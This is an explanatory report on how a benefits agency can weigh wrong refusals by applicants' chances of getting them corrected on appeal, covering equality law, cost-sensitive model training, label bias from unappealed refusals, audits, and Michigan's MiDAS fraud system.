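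Cai and colleagues found a similar effect from work requirements for food aid. They compared people aged 45–49, whom the requirements covered, with people aged 50–55, whom they didn't, in places with and without the requirements. Participation fell by 6.5 percentage points among those on the maximum benefit, who had the lowest incomes, and by 2.2 points among the rest. The study found no sign that the requirements screened out people without jobs more than people with jobs.

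Some hurdles work better. Deshpande and Li cite an experiment in Indonesia in which requiring people to apply in person mainly deterred better-off households. In another experiment, American households that received help applying for food aid qualified for smaller benefits and were healthier, on average, than existing recipients. Whether a hurdle selects the needy depends on what it demands and from whom. An appendix to Deshpande and Li's paper shows that Nichols and Zeckhauser's model gives the opposite result when a hurdle demands understanding instead of time.

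None of these studies measured appeals, which only people who have applied and been denied will face. But an online appeal that requires someone to find and document an error resembles the hurdles that screened out the wrong people. An agency shouldn't assume that people who don't appeal have little need unless it has checked a sample of them.

### What applicants value in an appeal

A recent experiment suggests that applicants would not consider leniency a fair exchange for losing the right to appeal. An agency might want to make that exchange if lowering a threshold prevents the same harm as an appeal.

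In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices, each between two hypothetical hiring systems. They randomly varied the share of qualified applicants each system wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), who made the decision, and whether a rejected applicant could have a human look again. They also varied whether the system offered an explanation, an independent bias audit, or the option of a human evaluation from the start.

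| Change to the system | Rise in the chance that applicants chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections cut from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human involved in the decision | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 points |
| Human evaluation available from the start | 12.9 points |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

If people value an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when there are more mistakes to correct. Each percentage point of wrongful rejections shifted choices by about 1.4 points. If applicants expected an appeal to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, it would spare 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the lowest error rate and 15 at the highest. By this rough calculation, the value of an appeal should have risen by about 14 points. The actual change was within 3 points,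 and Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 as negligible.

One explanation is that people value an appeal partly as a sign of respect, regardless of how many errors it corrects, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that appeals would work in a system with so many errors, or assumed that a system offering appeals was more accurate than its description suggested. The appeals were also free and hypothetical, and the participants were job seekers recruited online, who can usually apply elsewhere. Someone who depends on a single welfare agency may care much more about getting mistakes corrected.

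Still, an agency that abolished appeals and lowered its threshold couldn't assume that applicants would be just as satisfied. Even with the lower threshold of 0.35, the agency in the example wrongly refuses 100 people in Daniel's position, and they still need an appeal they can use.

### Equal-treatment law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects characteristics such as race, sex, age, religion and disability, but not poverty or a lack of help with forms. An agency can therefore treat people differently on either of those last two grounds without directly discriminating. It may directly discriminate, however, if it uses a protected characteristic to estimate who can appeal.

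Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and good intentions are no defence. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners because they tended to have less money, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated against him. An agency that gave one ethnic group a lower threshold because its members rarely appeal would face the same difficulty. Age is an exception, because an agency can justify direct age discrimination if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

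Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation can't justify the rule as proportionate. A single threshold combined with an online-only appeal in English could be indirect discrimination if it leaves more people of some national origins with uncorrected refusals. Weighting by case type could also discriminate indirectly. For example, a stricter test for cases that need only a bank statement could disadvantage a group whose members often lack bank accounts.

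American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact, though protection against disparate impact varies from one statute to another.

Disability is different because equal treatment may not be enough. If an agency's practices put disabled people at a substantial disadvantage, it must take reasonable steps to avoid that. Public bodies and service providers must plan for this before a disabled person asks. The Act also allows them to treat disabled people more favourably, so if Ruth isn't disabled, she couldn't claim disability discrimination when the agency eases the test for a disabled applicant. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act requires state and local agencies to make reasonable modifications unless these would fundamentally alter the programme.

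The obvious adjustment is to the appeal itself, such as a longer deadline, a large-print form or a home visit. It is less clear whether the duty could ever require a lower threshold. An agency that lowered the threshold but left the appeal unusable would struggle to argue that it had met the duty, since some disabled people would still be wrongly refused and have no way to challenge the decision.

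### Asking for sensitive information

To weight individuals by their ability to appeal, an agency must know something about that ability. Data protection law in Britain and the EU gives extra protection to information about health and ethnic origin. It doesn't extend this to language or literacy, though a person's first language can reveal their ethnic origin. People may also be reluctant to tell a benefits office that they can't read.

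An agency can reduce the intrusion by asking what help people need instead of why they need it. "Can we reach you by text?" and "Would you like someone to go through letters with you?" are easier to answer than questions about a diagnosis, and the answers are better evidence of whether the person could appeal. A deaf applicant with an interpreter may handle an appeal well, while someone without a disability may struggle with one because they have no fixed address.

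Some people will still keep quiet. If an eligible woman scores 0.7 and hides the fact that she can't read, individual weighting would class her with Ruth and refuse her. One-sided weighting would apply the ordinary threshold of 0.60, and she would get the grant. Under one-sided weighting, disclosing a difficulty can get someone an easier test, but hiding it doesn't lead to a stricter one, as it can under individual weighting.

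Individual weighting has another legal weakness, because having help can be a sign of disability. If many applicants have caseworkers because they are disabled, a stricter test for people with caseworkers would fall mainly on disabled people. Ruth might be one of them, and the agency would then be refusing her because she has help that she needs for her disability.

Weighting by case type needs only the personal information already in the file, and two people with the same kind of case and the same score get the same answer. In the example, it achieves less than one-sided weighting because it also eases the test for 1,500 people who could have appealed. An agency could start with case types, check them for proxies, and then add a one-sided easing for people who accept an offer of help. The agency would have to make the appeal accessible to disabled people in any case, and should then measure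 the correction rate again, since the easing might be unnecessary.

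## Training a model to weigh the chance of correction

An agency that has chosen a policy, such as a more lenient test for cases that people find hard to appeal, can build it into its system in several ways. It can keep the model and move the threshold, train the model so that some past mistakes count more than others, or change only which cases go to human reviewers.

| | Threshold after training | Weights during training | Choice of cases for review |
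|---|---|---|---|
| What the agency changes | The score an applicant needs | How much each past case counts | The order of the reviewers' list |
| What it does when the correction rate changes | Recalculates the threshold | Retrains the model | Re-ranks the list |
| What the method depends on | Calibrated scores | Correct records of who was eligible | Enough accurate reviewers |

Correction rates can change quickly. If the agency starts taking appeals by phone, *r* might rise within months, and any weights based on the old rate would be out of date. MetaCost, a method from 1999, has the same drawback. It relabels the training data to reflect the costs of errors and then trains the final model on the new labels, so, as *Misaligned by Design* (2025) points out, the model must be retrained whenever those costs change. A threshold is easier to update because it is a single number that anyone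 can read and change.

Human review also establishes the right answer for some people the model would have refused, and the agency needs those answers the next time it trains a model.

### Elkan's reweighting result

Most learning methods assume a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved how to adjust the training data so that a model with one threshold makes the decisions that another threshold calls for. Let *t* be the threshold that the costs justify and *t₀* the one the learning method uses. The agency should multiply the number of ineligible examples by

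*t* / (1 − *t*) × (1 − *t₀*) / *t₀*.

When *t₀* is 0.5, the second fraction equals 1, so the factor is *A*/*C*, the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a wrong refusal. With the grant's costs, the factor is 0.55 (3,000/5,460) if appeals correct 10% of wrong refusals and 1.79 (3,000/1,680) if they correct 80%.

Suppose the training data contain 100 people with the same features, 50 of them eligible. At a correction rate of 10%, the threshold is 0.35, so the agency should approve people like these. If the agency reweights the training data instead, the 50 ineligible people count as 27.5. The model learns that 50 out of 77.5 are eligible, so it gives the group a score of 0.65 and approves them at a threshold of 0.5. At a correction rate of 80%, the 50 ineligible people count as about 89, the score falls to 0.36, and the model refuses them. Without reweighting, a threshold of 0.64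 would also refuse them.

*mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, explains that the agency can instead keep the weight of the ineligible examples unchanged and multiply the weight of the eligible ones by the inverse factor. The guide notes that the theoretical weight doesn't always work best and shows how to tune it by trial. If the learning method doesn't accept weights, the agency has to copy or delete examples. Ling and Sheng warn that copying can lead a model to fit the quirks of the repeated examples, while deleting wastes data.

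*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Learning in Neural Networks for Misclassification Cost Problems* (2021) extends Elkan's result to subgroups with different thresholds. Under the policy of weighting by case type, the thresholds were 0.67 for cases that a bank statement would settle and 0.48 for the rest. The agency could get the same decisions by counting each ineligible training example about 2.1 times in the first group and 0.9 times in the second, then using a threshold of 0.5 for everybody.

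### Counting the same cost twice

One network tested by Vanderschueren and colleagues did badly because its training and its threshold both accounted for the same costs. An agency could easily make this mistake if one team trains the model and another sets the threshold.

Suppose the correction rate is 10% and the agency both reweights its data and lowers its threshold to 0.35. It then approves everyone above 0.23 on the original probability scale, as though a wrong refusal cost $9,937 instead of $5,460. Among the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, it approves the 100 scored at 0.3, whom it should have refused. It avoids 30 wrong refusals, which would have cost $163,800, but makes 70 wrong approvals, which cost $210,000.

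At a correction rate of 80%, the same mistake makes the agency too strict. The effective threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.76, so the agency refuses the 200 people scored at 0.7. Refusing them saves $180,000 in wrong approvals but costs $235,200 in wrong refusals.

A team that inherits a reweighted model can reverse the weighting before it applies a threshold. If *s* is the model's score and *w* is the weight on ineligible examples, the original probability is

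*w* × *s* / (*w* × *s* + 1 − *s*).

With *w* at 0.55 and *s* at 0.65, this gives 0.5, the true share of eligible people in the group of 100.

Elkan himself advised training on the data as they are and setting the threshold afterwards. He argued that reweighting has little effect on what some standard methods learn. A Bayesian classifier, for example, models eligible and ineligible people separately, so changing their proportions alters only its estimate of how common each group is and doesn't help it tell them apart. Vanderschueren and colleagues likewise found that the decision rule generally affected costs more than the training method did.

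### Weights for individual cases

If correction rates differ between people, the weights can differ too. A common training method penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The version with case-dependent costs that Vanderschueren and colleagues describe multiplies each penalty by the cost of the mistake:

loss = −[*C<sub>i</sub>* × *y<sub>i</sub>* × log *s<sub>i</sub>* + *A<sub>i</sub>* × (1 − *y<sub>i</sub>*) × log(1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*)].

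Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if person *i* is eligible and 0 if not, and *s<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score. A wrong refusal costs $5,460 for someone like Daniel and $1,140 for someone like Ruth. If both are eligible and score 0.7, the penalty is 4.8 times as large for Daniel's case as for Ruth's, so training does more to raise the scores of people whose files resemble his.

Weighting can raise Daniel's score above Ruth's only if something in the file distinguishes them. Suppose the file contains nothing about phones or caseworkers, and half of the 100 people scored at 0.5 are like Ruth and half are like Daniel. After weighting, they all score 0.52, which is equivalent to using a single threshold based on the average correction rate. But if the file contains postcodes and people like Daniel are concentrated in certain ones, the model will become more lenient towards everyone there, including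 people with caseworkers. The agency would then be treating people differently by postcode without having decided to, whereas with a threshold it has to state whom it is treating differently.

Weighting is most likely to help when the model is too simple to fit everyone well. If the boundary between approvals and refusals is a straight line, using the same error weights for everyone only shifts the line, while weights that vary by case can also tilt it. The model can then be more accurate where mistakes do more harm, but it will make more mistakes elsewhere. A flexible model with plenty of data can avoid this tradeoff, so the threshold alone can account for differences in harm.

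### MISOB

*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes MISOB, short for "minimax social burden", a training method that gives extra weight to eligible people for whom a refusal is hard to overcome. The paper appeared at the AAAI 2026 conference.

Social burden is the average cost that a model imposes on eligible people by refusing them. For any group, it is

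(1 − true positive rate) × average cost to the eligible people refused,

where the true positive rate is the share of eligible people the model approves. Suppose getting past a refusal costs 10 units in each of two groups, and the model refuses 30% of eligible people in the first and 10% in the second. The burdens are 3 and 1. A measure that looked only at people who had been refused would find no difference.

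The method works as follows:

1. Train a model in the ordinary way.
2. For each eligible person in the training data whom the model refuses, find a nearby profile that it would approve. The distance to that profile is the person's burden, *b*. Everyone else has a burden of zero.
3. Give each person the weight 1 + α*N* × *b*/Σ*b*, where *N* is the number of people, Σ*b* is their total burden, and α controls the strength of the adjustment.
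4. Retrain the model with these weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

Suppose four people have burdens of 0, 0, 1 and 3, for a total of 4. With α at 0.3, each weight is 1 + 0.3 × 4 × *b*/4, so the weights are 1, 1, 1.3 and 1.9. If the retrained model approves the fourth person but still refuses the third, whose burden remains 1, the total burden falls to 1 and the third person's weight rises to 2.2.

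The extra weight always adds up to α*N*, however small the total burden becomes. In a dataset of 10,000 people with only one eligible person still refused, that person would have a weight of 3,001. A single unusual or wrongly recorded case could then distort the model. Barrainkua and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether the procedure converges.

They tested MISOB on Adult, a standard dataset of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used a small neural network, set α to 0.3 and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. The table shows their results by gender when they used a search method called Growing Spheres to find the nearest approved profiles.

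| | Ordinary training | MISOB |
|---|---|---|
| Social burden, worse-off group | 4.73 | 2.59 |
| True positive rate, worse-off group | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MISOB doesn't use gender or race in training, so the same model can be checked for any grouping. The worst burden among racial groups fell from 4.56 to 3.01, but the gap between groups grew from 0.03 to 0.85 because some groups gained more than others. This is still an improvement by the "levelling up" standard of Mittelstadt and colleagues. Values of α above 0.5 could reduce accuracy.

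Unchanged accuracy is less reassuring than it seems. On the same data, a method for equalising true positive rates between men and women produced a model that approved nobody but was still 80% accurate. If accuracy stays the same while wrong refusals fall, wrong approvals must rise by the same number. At the grant's costs, exchanging one wrong refusal for one wrong approval is worthwhile only if the correction rate is below about 56%. MISOB's weights don't include the cost of a wrong approval, so the agency would have to choose α by comparing the models' total costs on cases kept out of training.

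### Replacing distance with appeal burden

MISOB measures burden as the distance between a person's recorded features and an approved profile. This measure comes from algorithmic recourse, which assumes that the person should change. Ruth and Daniel have the same features on file, so MISOB would assign them the same burden and the same weight, though only one of them can appeal. Barrainkua and colleagues say that real burdens are more complex than their measure.

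To use the method for appeals, the agency would replace the distance with *C*, the expected cost of a wrong refusal at that person's correction rate. Anyone the model doesn't wrongly refuse would still have a burden of zero. In a dataset of four people where the model wrongly refuses one person like Ruth and one like Daniel, their burdens are $1,140 and $5,460. With α at 0.3, their weights are 1.21 and 1.99.

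The agency would need an estimate of *r* for every past case, in practice one for each type of case. The file would also need to contain the case type, or the extra weight would spread to everyone with similar features. Barrainkua and colleagues did not test this version, so their results can't show how well it would work.

A more basic obstacle is that MISOB gives extra weight only to people whom the data record as eligible. The Adult dataset includes census income for everyone in it, but the agency's files record Daniel as a correct refusal, so his burden would be zero and his weight 1.

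### When unappealed refusals count as correct

Label bias arises when the recorded answers in training data are wrong more often for some people than for others. A benefits agency creates it by marking a refusal correct whenever nobody overturned it.

Suppose the old rules refused everyone with an unexplained deposit in their bank account, and half of them were eligible. The agency has records of 1,000 such people in Ruth's position and 1,000 in Daniel's.

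| | Placed like Ruth | Placed like Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly eligible | 500 | 500 |
| Correction rate | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded as eligible | 450 | 50 |
| Probability a model learns | 45% | 5% |

If the file shows who has a phone or a caseworker, a model trained on these records predicts that people with neither are hardly ever eligible. If it doesn't, the model gives everyone a 25% chance of being eligible. In both cases, the new model keeps refusing people like Daniel. Their refusals go into the next set of training data, and few are overturned on appeal.

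Weighting the loss doesn't solve this, because most of the people who should get the extra weight have the wrong label. With correct labels, the weights of $5,460 and $3,000 would give people like Daniel a score of 0.65. With the recorded labels, their score is 0.09, and the model refuses them. Applying a threshold of 0.35 to the unweighted score also fails, because that score is only 0.05.

If the agency knows the correction rate, it can adjust for it. *Probabilistic Decoupling of Labels in Classification* (2019) sets out a result by Elkan and Keith Noto for data in which only some of the true positives have a label. When no negative is ever mislabelled as positive,

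recorded probability = labelling rate × true probability.

For people the agency used to refuse, the labelling rate is *r*. Dividing each group's recorded rate by its labelling rate (45% by 0.9 and 5% by 0.1) gives the correct 50% for both. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) notes that one can instead multiply the threshold by the labelling rate. For people like Daniel, this lowers the threshold from 0.35 to 0.035, so the recorded 5% is enough for approval.

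Dividing by *r* is risky when *r* is small. If the agency knows only that *r* is between 7% and 13%, a recorded 5% could mean a true probability of anything from 38% to 71%. The method also assumes that eligible people in a group are equally likely to get a correction. If people with well-documented files win more often, dividing by the average overestimates their chance of being eligible and underestimates everyone else's.

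Leaving out every unappealed refusal creates a different bias. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 people like Daniel appeal and 50 win. A model trained only on the decided appeals would learn that 83% of people like Daniel are eligible. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines whose outcome anyone observes. Banks face it because they never see whether the people they turned down would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes two common responses. Some lenders train on accepted applicants as if they were the whole population, while others fill in estimated outcomes for rejected applicants, a method called reject inference. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that training only on accepted people can optimize the wrong objective.

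A benefits agency has a better remedy than a bank because it can find out whether someone it refused was eligible. It should record unappealed refusals as unknown, re-review a random sample of them, and use the results as training labels. If it re-reviews 100 of 2,000 unappealed refusals, it should count each one 20 times in training so that the sample represents the whole group. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) calls this inverse propensity weighting and warns that results become unstable when the chance of selection is small. With only 20 re-reviews, each case would count 100 times, and the result of one case would change the estimated share of eligible people in the group by five percentage points. As with calibration, the agency also needs a sample of approvals.

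### Past decisions in a language model's instructions

Label bias can also affect a language model not trained on the agency's files. Some systems look up similar past cases and show them to the model alongside the rules. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how such cases affect the model's decisions. They wrote 65 borderline requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, such as refund rules and insurance terms. With each request, they showed the model three nearly identical past cases and varied only the recorded decisions.

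Changing the three past decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and 33 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. One request concerned a computer game whose advertised co-operative mode had disappeared after an update. DeepSeek approved this refund in none of six attempts when the past decisions were "deny", and in all six when they were "approve". When the past cases resembled a different request under the same policy, the increase for DeepSeek fell to 9 points.

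A system that retrieved refusals resembling Daniel's could therefore repeat them, even if the written rules favoured him. Past cases can influence a model even without their recorded decisions. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek only the facts of past cases, it approved requests 26 percentage points less often beside strong cases than beside weak ones, perhaps because the request looked worse by comparison. An agency could retrieve only cases that a re-review has confirmed, but it would still need to test how those cases affect decisions.

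### Stating the costs in the instructions

The simplest way to make a language model weigh errors is to tell it how bad each kind of error is. Several experiments in 2026 tested this on medical decisions, where missing an illness and raising a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Each experiment compared a model's decisions with the ones that followed from the stated harms.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025, on four diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, whether to diagnose, rule out or defer. They used the answers to estimate the penalties that best explained the model's choices. When they stated penalties in the instructions, the estimates usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or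 too much. The estimates for GPT-5 moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning.

The models also could not accurately describe how they weighed errors. The weightings they reported accounted for only 24–60% of their decisions, while the estimated weightings accounted for 61–82%. Some models deferred almost every case unless the researchers supplied a probability. A benefits agency that let such a model choose the cases for human review could overwhelm its reviewers.

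Newer models did better in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026), a study of emergency triage that used 1,248 variations of written cases and seven cost ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed the ratios closely even with minimal reasoning. DeepSeek V4 models did so with reasoning switched on, but barely responded to the ratios with it off. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their decisions in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extreme ratios. When no costs were stated, the ratios implied by the models' decisions varied widely and changed with the amount of reasoning. An agency that states no costs therefore accepts whatever trade-off its chosen model makes.

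The wording of a cost ratio can matter as much as its value. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four models 11 cost ratios in three phrasings. A model passed with a given phrasing if raising the cost of a missed illness made it more likely to answer "high risk" and raising the cost of a false alarm made it less likely. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing passed. Both were larger models with the original wording, and both failed with the paraphrases. In most of the failures, the model responded to a bigger number in much the same way whichever error it described. Information about the costs was present in the models' internal activity but didn't reliably affect the answer. These models date from 2024, so the failure rate is a poor guide to current ones, but the rewording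 test is easy to repeat.

These experiments tested whether models act on a cost ratio, but none told a model how often people get wrong refusals corrected. A model told that "appeals correct 10% of wrong refusals in cases like this" would first have to work out the ratio from that rate and the cost of each outcome. The agency should do that calculation itself and give the model the result, for instance that a wrong refusal is 1.8 times as bad as a wrong approval. It should also keep information about an applicant's caseworker or phone out of the file unless it bears on eligibility, since the model could treat it as evidence of whether the person qualifies.

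### Fine-tuning, or a rule outside the model

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports an experiment in fine-tuning six small models, which means training them further on examples of the task. An agency might run models of this kind on its own computers to keep files private. Before fine-tuning, between a quarter and a half of the models' direct answers contradicted the probability they had just given. For example, a model might put the chance of an event at 30% and still not act, even though the consequences justified acting at any chance above 9%.

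The researchers asked each model for a probability before mentioning any costs. They then trained it to keep that probability and choose the action with the lower expected cost. Because they used the model's own probabilities in the training data instead of the recorded outcomes, the method wouldn't pass on the label bias in an agency's files. But it wouldn't correct a model that already underestimated people like Daniel.

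When trained to write out the calculation, three of the larger models misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar wording. The skill carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to give only short answers still made errors in 16–43% of cases when their training had included no descriptions of that type.

The same researchers replaced one or both costs with irrelevant text in half of the cases. Untrained models answering directly recognised which costs, if any, were missing only 11–43% of the time. After training, five of the six models were right at least 93% of the time. Using two models, one to check that the costs were complete and another to make the decision, generally gave the best results. A benefits agency could use a similar check to stop cases that lack an estimate of *r*.

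The agency can avoid most of these problems by asking the language model only for a probability and applying the threshold in ordinary software. The software always follows the costs, and changing *r* doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. The agency should ask for the probability in a separate query that doesn't mention costs, because the small models' stated probabilities shifted when the prompt included them.

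The probabilities may still be wrong. In the triage study, most models were poorly calibrated, though they ranked patients well. Yamin and colleagues therefore suggest testing thresholds on cases that experts have reviewed and choosing the one with the lowest total loss. A benefits agency could run these tests on its re-reviewed cases, and would need to repeat them whenever it changed models.

No threshold can make up for a model that can't apply the rules correctly. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six language models on insurance claims and found that 74–80% of their decisions about whether to pay were correct. On medical claims, the figure was 65–74%.

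Language models also explain refusals to the people affected. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) finds that an explanation can give a true reason for a refusal and still fail to help the person who acts on it, for instance because another rule also disqualifies them. Asking the model to list every rule that applies removes much of the problem. The study tests advice about changing one's circumstances, which does not help Daniel because he already qualifies. In each of the study's eligibility systems, no workable change existed for more than half of the sampled refusals.

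## Auditing whether the weighting works

An agency can choose a sensible threshold and still run software that doesn't apply it. Even if the software applies the threshold correctly, the same people may still go without their money, because the agency's estimate of *r* was wrong or something else has changed. An auditor should check the documents first, then how the system treats test cases, and then what happens to real applicants, because outcome figures mean little unless someone can establish which policy produced them.

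In this example, Ruth and Daniel's agency has adopted one-sided weighting. Applicants usually need a score of 0.60, but those who have accepted an offer of help because they would struggle to appeal need only 0.35.

### The documents

The agency should record who decided how much weight to give each error, what correction rates they assumed, and what data they based those rates on. A correction rate copied from the success rate of appeals fails this check. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which investigated an unlawful Australian programme for collecting welfare debts, recommended that agencies document the assumptions behind such programmes, including the sources of their data, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

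The auditor can then recalculate the threshold from those costs and rates. If the result is 0.60 but the software uses 0.65, someone has changed a cost, a rate or the threshold without updating the rest.

The auditor must also establish when each version of the policy applied. Gaikwad and colleagues classify each governance document by its date and by whether it is in effect, enacted but not yet applicable, advisory, proposed or absent. If a committee approved the easier test in March but engineers installed it in June, decisions between those dates were made under the old policy. Such gaps are common. One review that Gaikwad and colleagues cite could confirm that US agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

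### Paired test cases

For a paired test, the auditor makes two copies of a real applicant's file that differ only in the information about recourse. One copy lists a caseworker and a working phone. The other lists neither and records that the applicant accepted help. Under the stated rule, the system should refuse both copies below 0.35, approve both at 0.60 or above, and approve only the copy with weaker recourse in between.

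The table gives invented results for 1,000 pairs, with the results that the rule predicts in bold.

| Score | Pairs | Both refused | Only weaker recourse approved | Both approved | Only stronger recourse approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.35 | 300 | **291** | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 to just under 0.60 | 400 | 52 | **340** | 8 | 0 |
| 0.60 or above | 300 | 0 | 0 | **288** | 12 |

The outcome should have changed in 400 pairs but didn't in 60 of them (15%). It changed unexpectedly in 21 of the other 600. The 12 pairs in the last column are the most serious, because weaker recourse should never make refusal more likely.

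The scores help to find the cause. If all 12 pairs scored between 0.60 and 0.80, the software may be reverting to the agency's old threshold of 0.80 whenever the phone field is blank. That would also explain the 52 pairs in which it refused both copies, if the stronger copies were refused correctly and the weaker ones met the old threshold. Alternatively, the model may treat the lack of a caseworker as evidence against eligibility, as it could after training on unappealed refusals. In that case the two copies would have different scores, even though recourse is supposed to affect only the threshold.

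The system gave the predicted result in 92% of pairs, but that figure is a poor summary. A system that ignored recourse would give the predicted result in 90% of randomly chosen pairs, because only 100 of the agency's 1,000 typical applicants score between 0.35 and 0.60. The auditor should test more cases in that range and report the results for each range separately.

If an audit finds no violations in *n* randomly chosen pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1% for 300 pairs. A language model may give different answers to the same file, so the auditor should also run identical copies of some files to measure how often that happens.

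The test has to match the policy. If the agency weights by case type, changing whether the person has a phone or caseworker should never change the outcome. To test the weighting, the auditor would instead vary whether a bank statement or another office's record could settle the dispute.

### Outcomes for real applicants

Paired tests can't show whether the easier test helps people, because that depends on what happens after a refusal. The most direct measure is the number of uncorrected wrong refusals per 1,000 eligible people:

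1,000 × share of eligible people refused × (1 − *r*).

The agency needs random re-review to estimate both the share and *r*. It should also count wrong approvals, and report both figures by group, before and after the change. The earlier example of 10,000 applicants predicts these results:

| | Placed like Ruth, before and after | Placed like Daniel, before | Placed like Daniel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
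| Uncorrected wrong refusals per 1,000 eligible people | 17 | 150 | 75 |
| Wrong approvals per 1,000 ineligible people | 250 | 250 | 375 |

If wrong approvals rise across the agency but uncorrected refusals hardly fall, the easier test is probably reaching people who could have appealed.

Comparing error rates alone would miss much of the harm. In the next table, each invented group has 1,000 eligible people.

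| Group | Wrongly refused | Correction rate | Never corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| B | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| C | 300 | 90% | 30 |

Groups A and B have equal error rates, but nine times as many people in B never get their money. Barrainkua and colleagues note that approving the same share of eligible people in every group doesn't guarantee that the groups bear a similar social burden. Groups A and C have equal correction rates, but C has three times as many lasting refusals because the agency refuses more eligible people in C.

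An audit should measure delay separately. If 60 of 100 wrongly refused people get their money after a median of 40 days and the other 40 never do, the median leaves out the people who fared worst. It would even fall if the agency stopped correcting its slowest cases. A better measure is the share of all wrongly refused people whom the agency paid within 30, 90 and 365 days.

### Staged and randomised rollouts

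A fall in uncorrected refusals after the change could have another cause, such as a new telephone line for appeals. To help separate the weighting's effect from other causes, auditors can compare offices that have adopted it with offices that haven't. Suppose uncorrected refusals among people like Daniel fall from 150 to 70 per 1,000 in the first group of offices, and from 150 to 130 in the second. The first group's rate fell by 80 per 1,000, but 20 of that would probably have happened anyway, so the weighting's estimated effect is a reduction of 60 per 1,000.

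This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new policy. The assumption is weak if managers chose the best-run offices to go first. Randomising the order makes it much safer, and every office still gets the policy eventually. The economists in Jharkhand isolated the effect of the fingerprint check this way.

Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the shares of eligible people with an uncorrected refusal under the old and new policies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, each arm of the trial needs about

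*n* = 7.84 × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

eligible people. Detecting a fall from 15% to 7.5% takes about 275 people like Daniel in each arm if the agency randomises individuals. Randomising offices takes more, because people at the same office share staff and procedures. With 50 such people per office and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, each arm needs about 545 people, or 11 offices.

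Randomising offices may still be better. If the new policy leads to fewer appeals, reviewers have more time for appeals from the comparison group, so a trial that randomised individuals would underestimate the benefit. Randomising offices avoids this problem if each office has its own appeals staff. The agency could also offer help with appeals at a third group of offices, instead of a lower threshold, to find out which does more good for the money.

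### MiDAS and the people who never appealed

Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to identify fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a decision by the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, describes how it worked. If someone had earned income during a quarter but reported none for any week of it, the system automatically found fraud. It sent multiple-choice questionnaires to claimants' online accounts without telling them why they were suspected.

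Appeals did expose a serious problem. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites a state audit that found fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals. An official looking only at that figure might have concluded that appeals were correcting the system's mistakes.

The agency later reviewed the cases that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that appeals had resolved 4,955 fraud cases and that another 62,784 had not been appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 unappealed findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some involvement, or about 44,100 in total. Even if all 4,955 appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected only about 10% of the wrong fraud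 findings.

These figures concern accusations of fraud, not eligibility. The agency said that in most of the reversals, the person had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The 85% is lower than the 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), a figure from an earlier review of only some of the cases.

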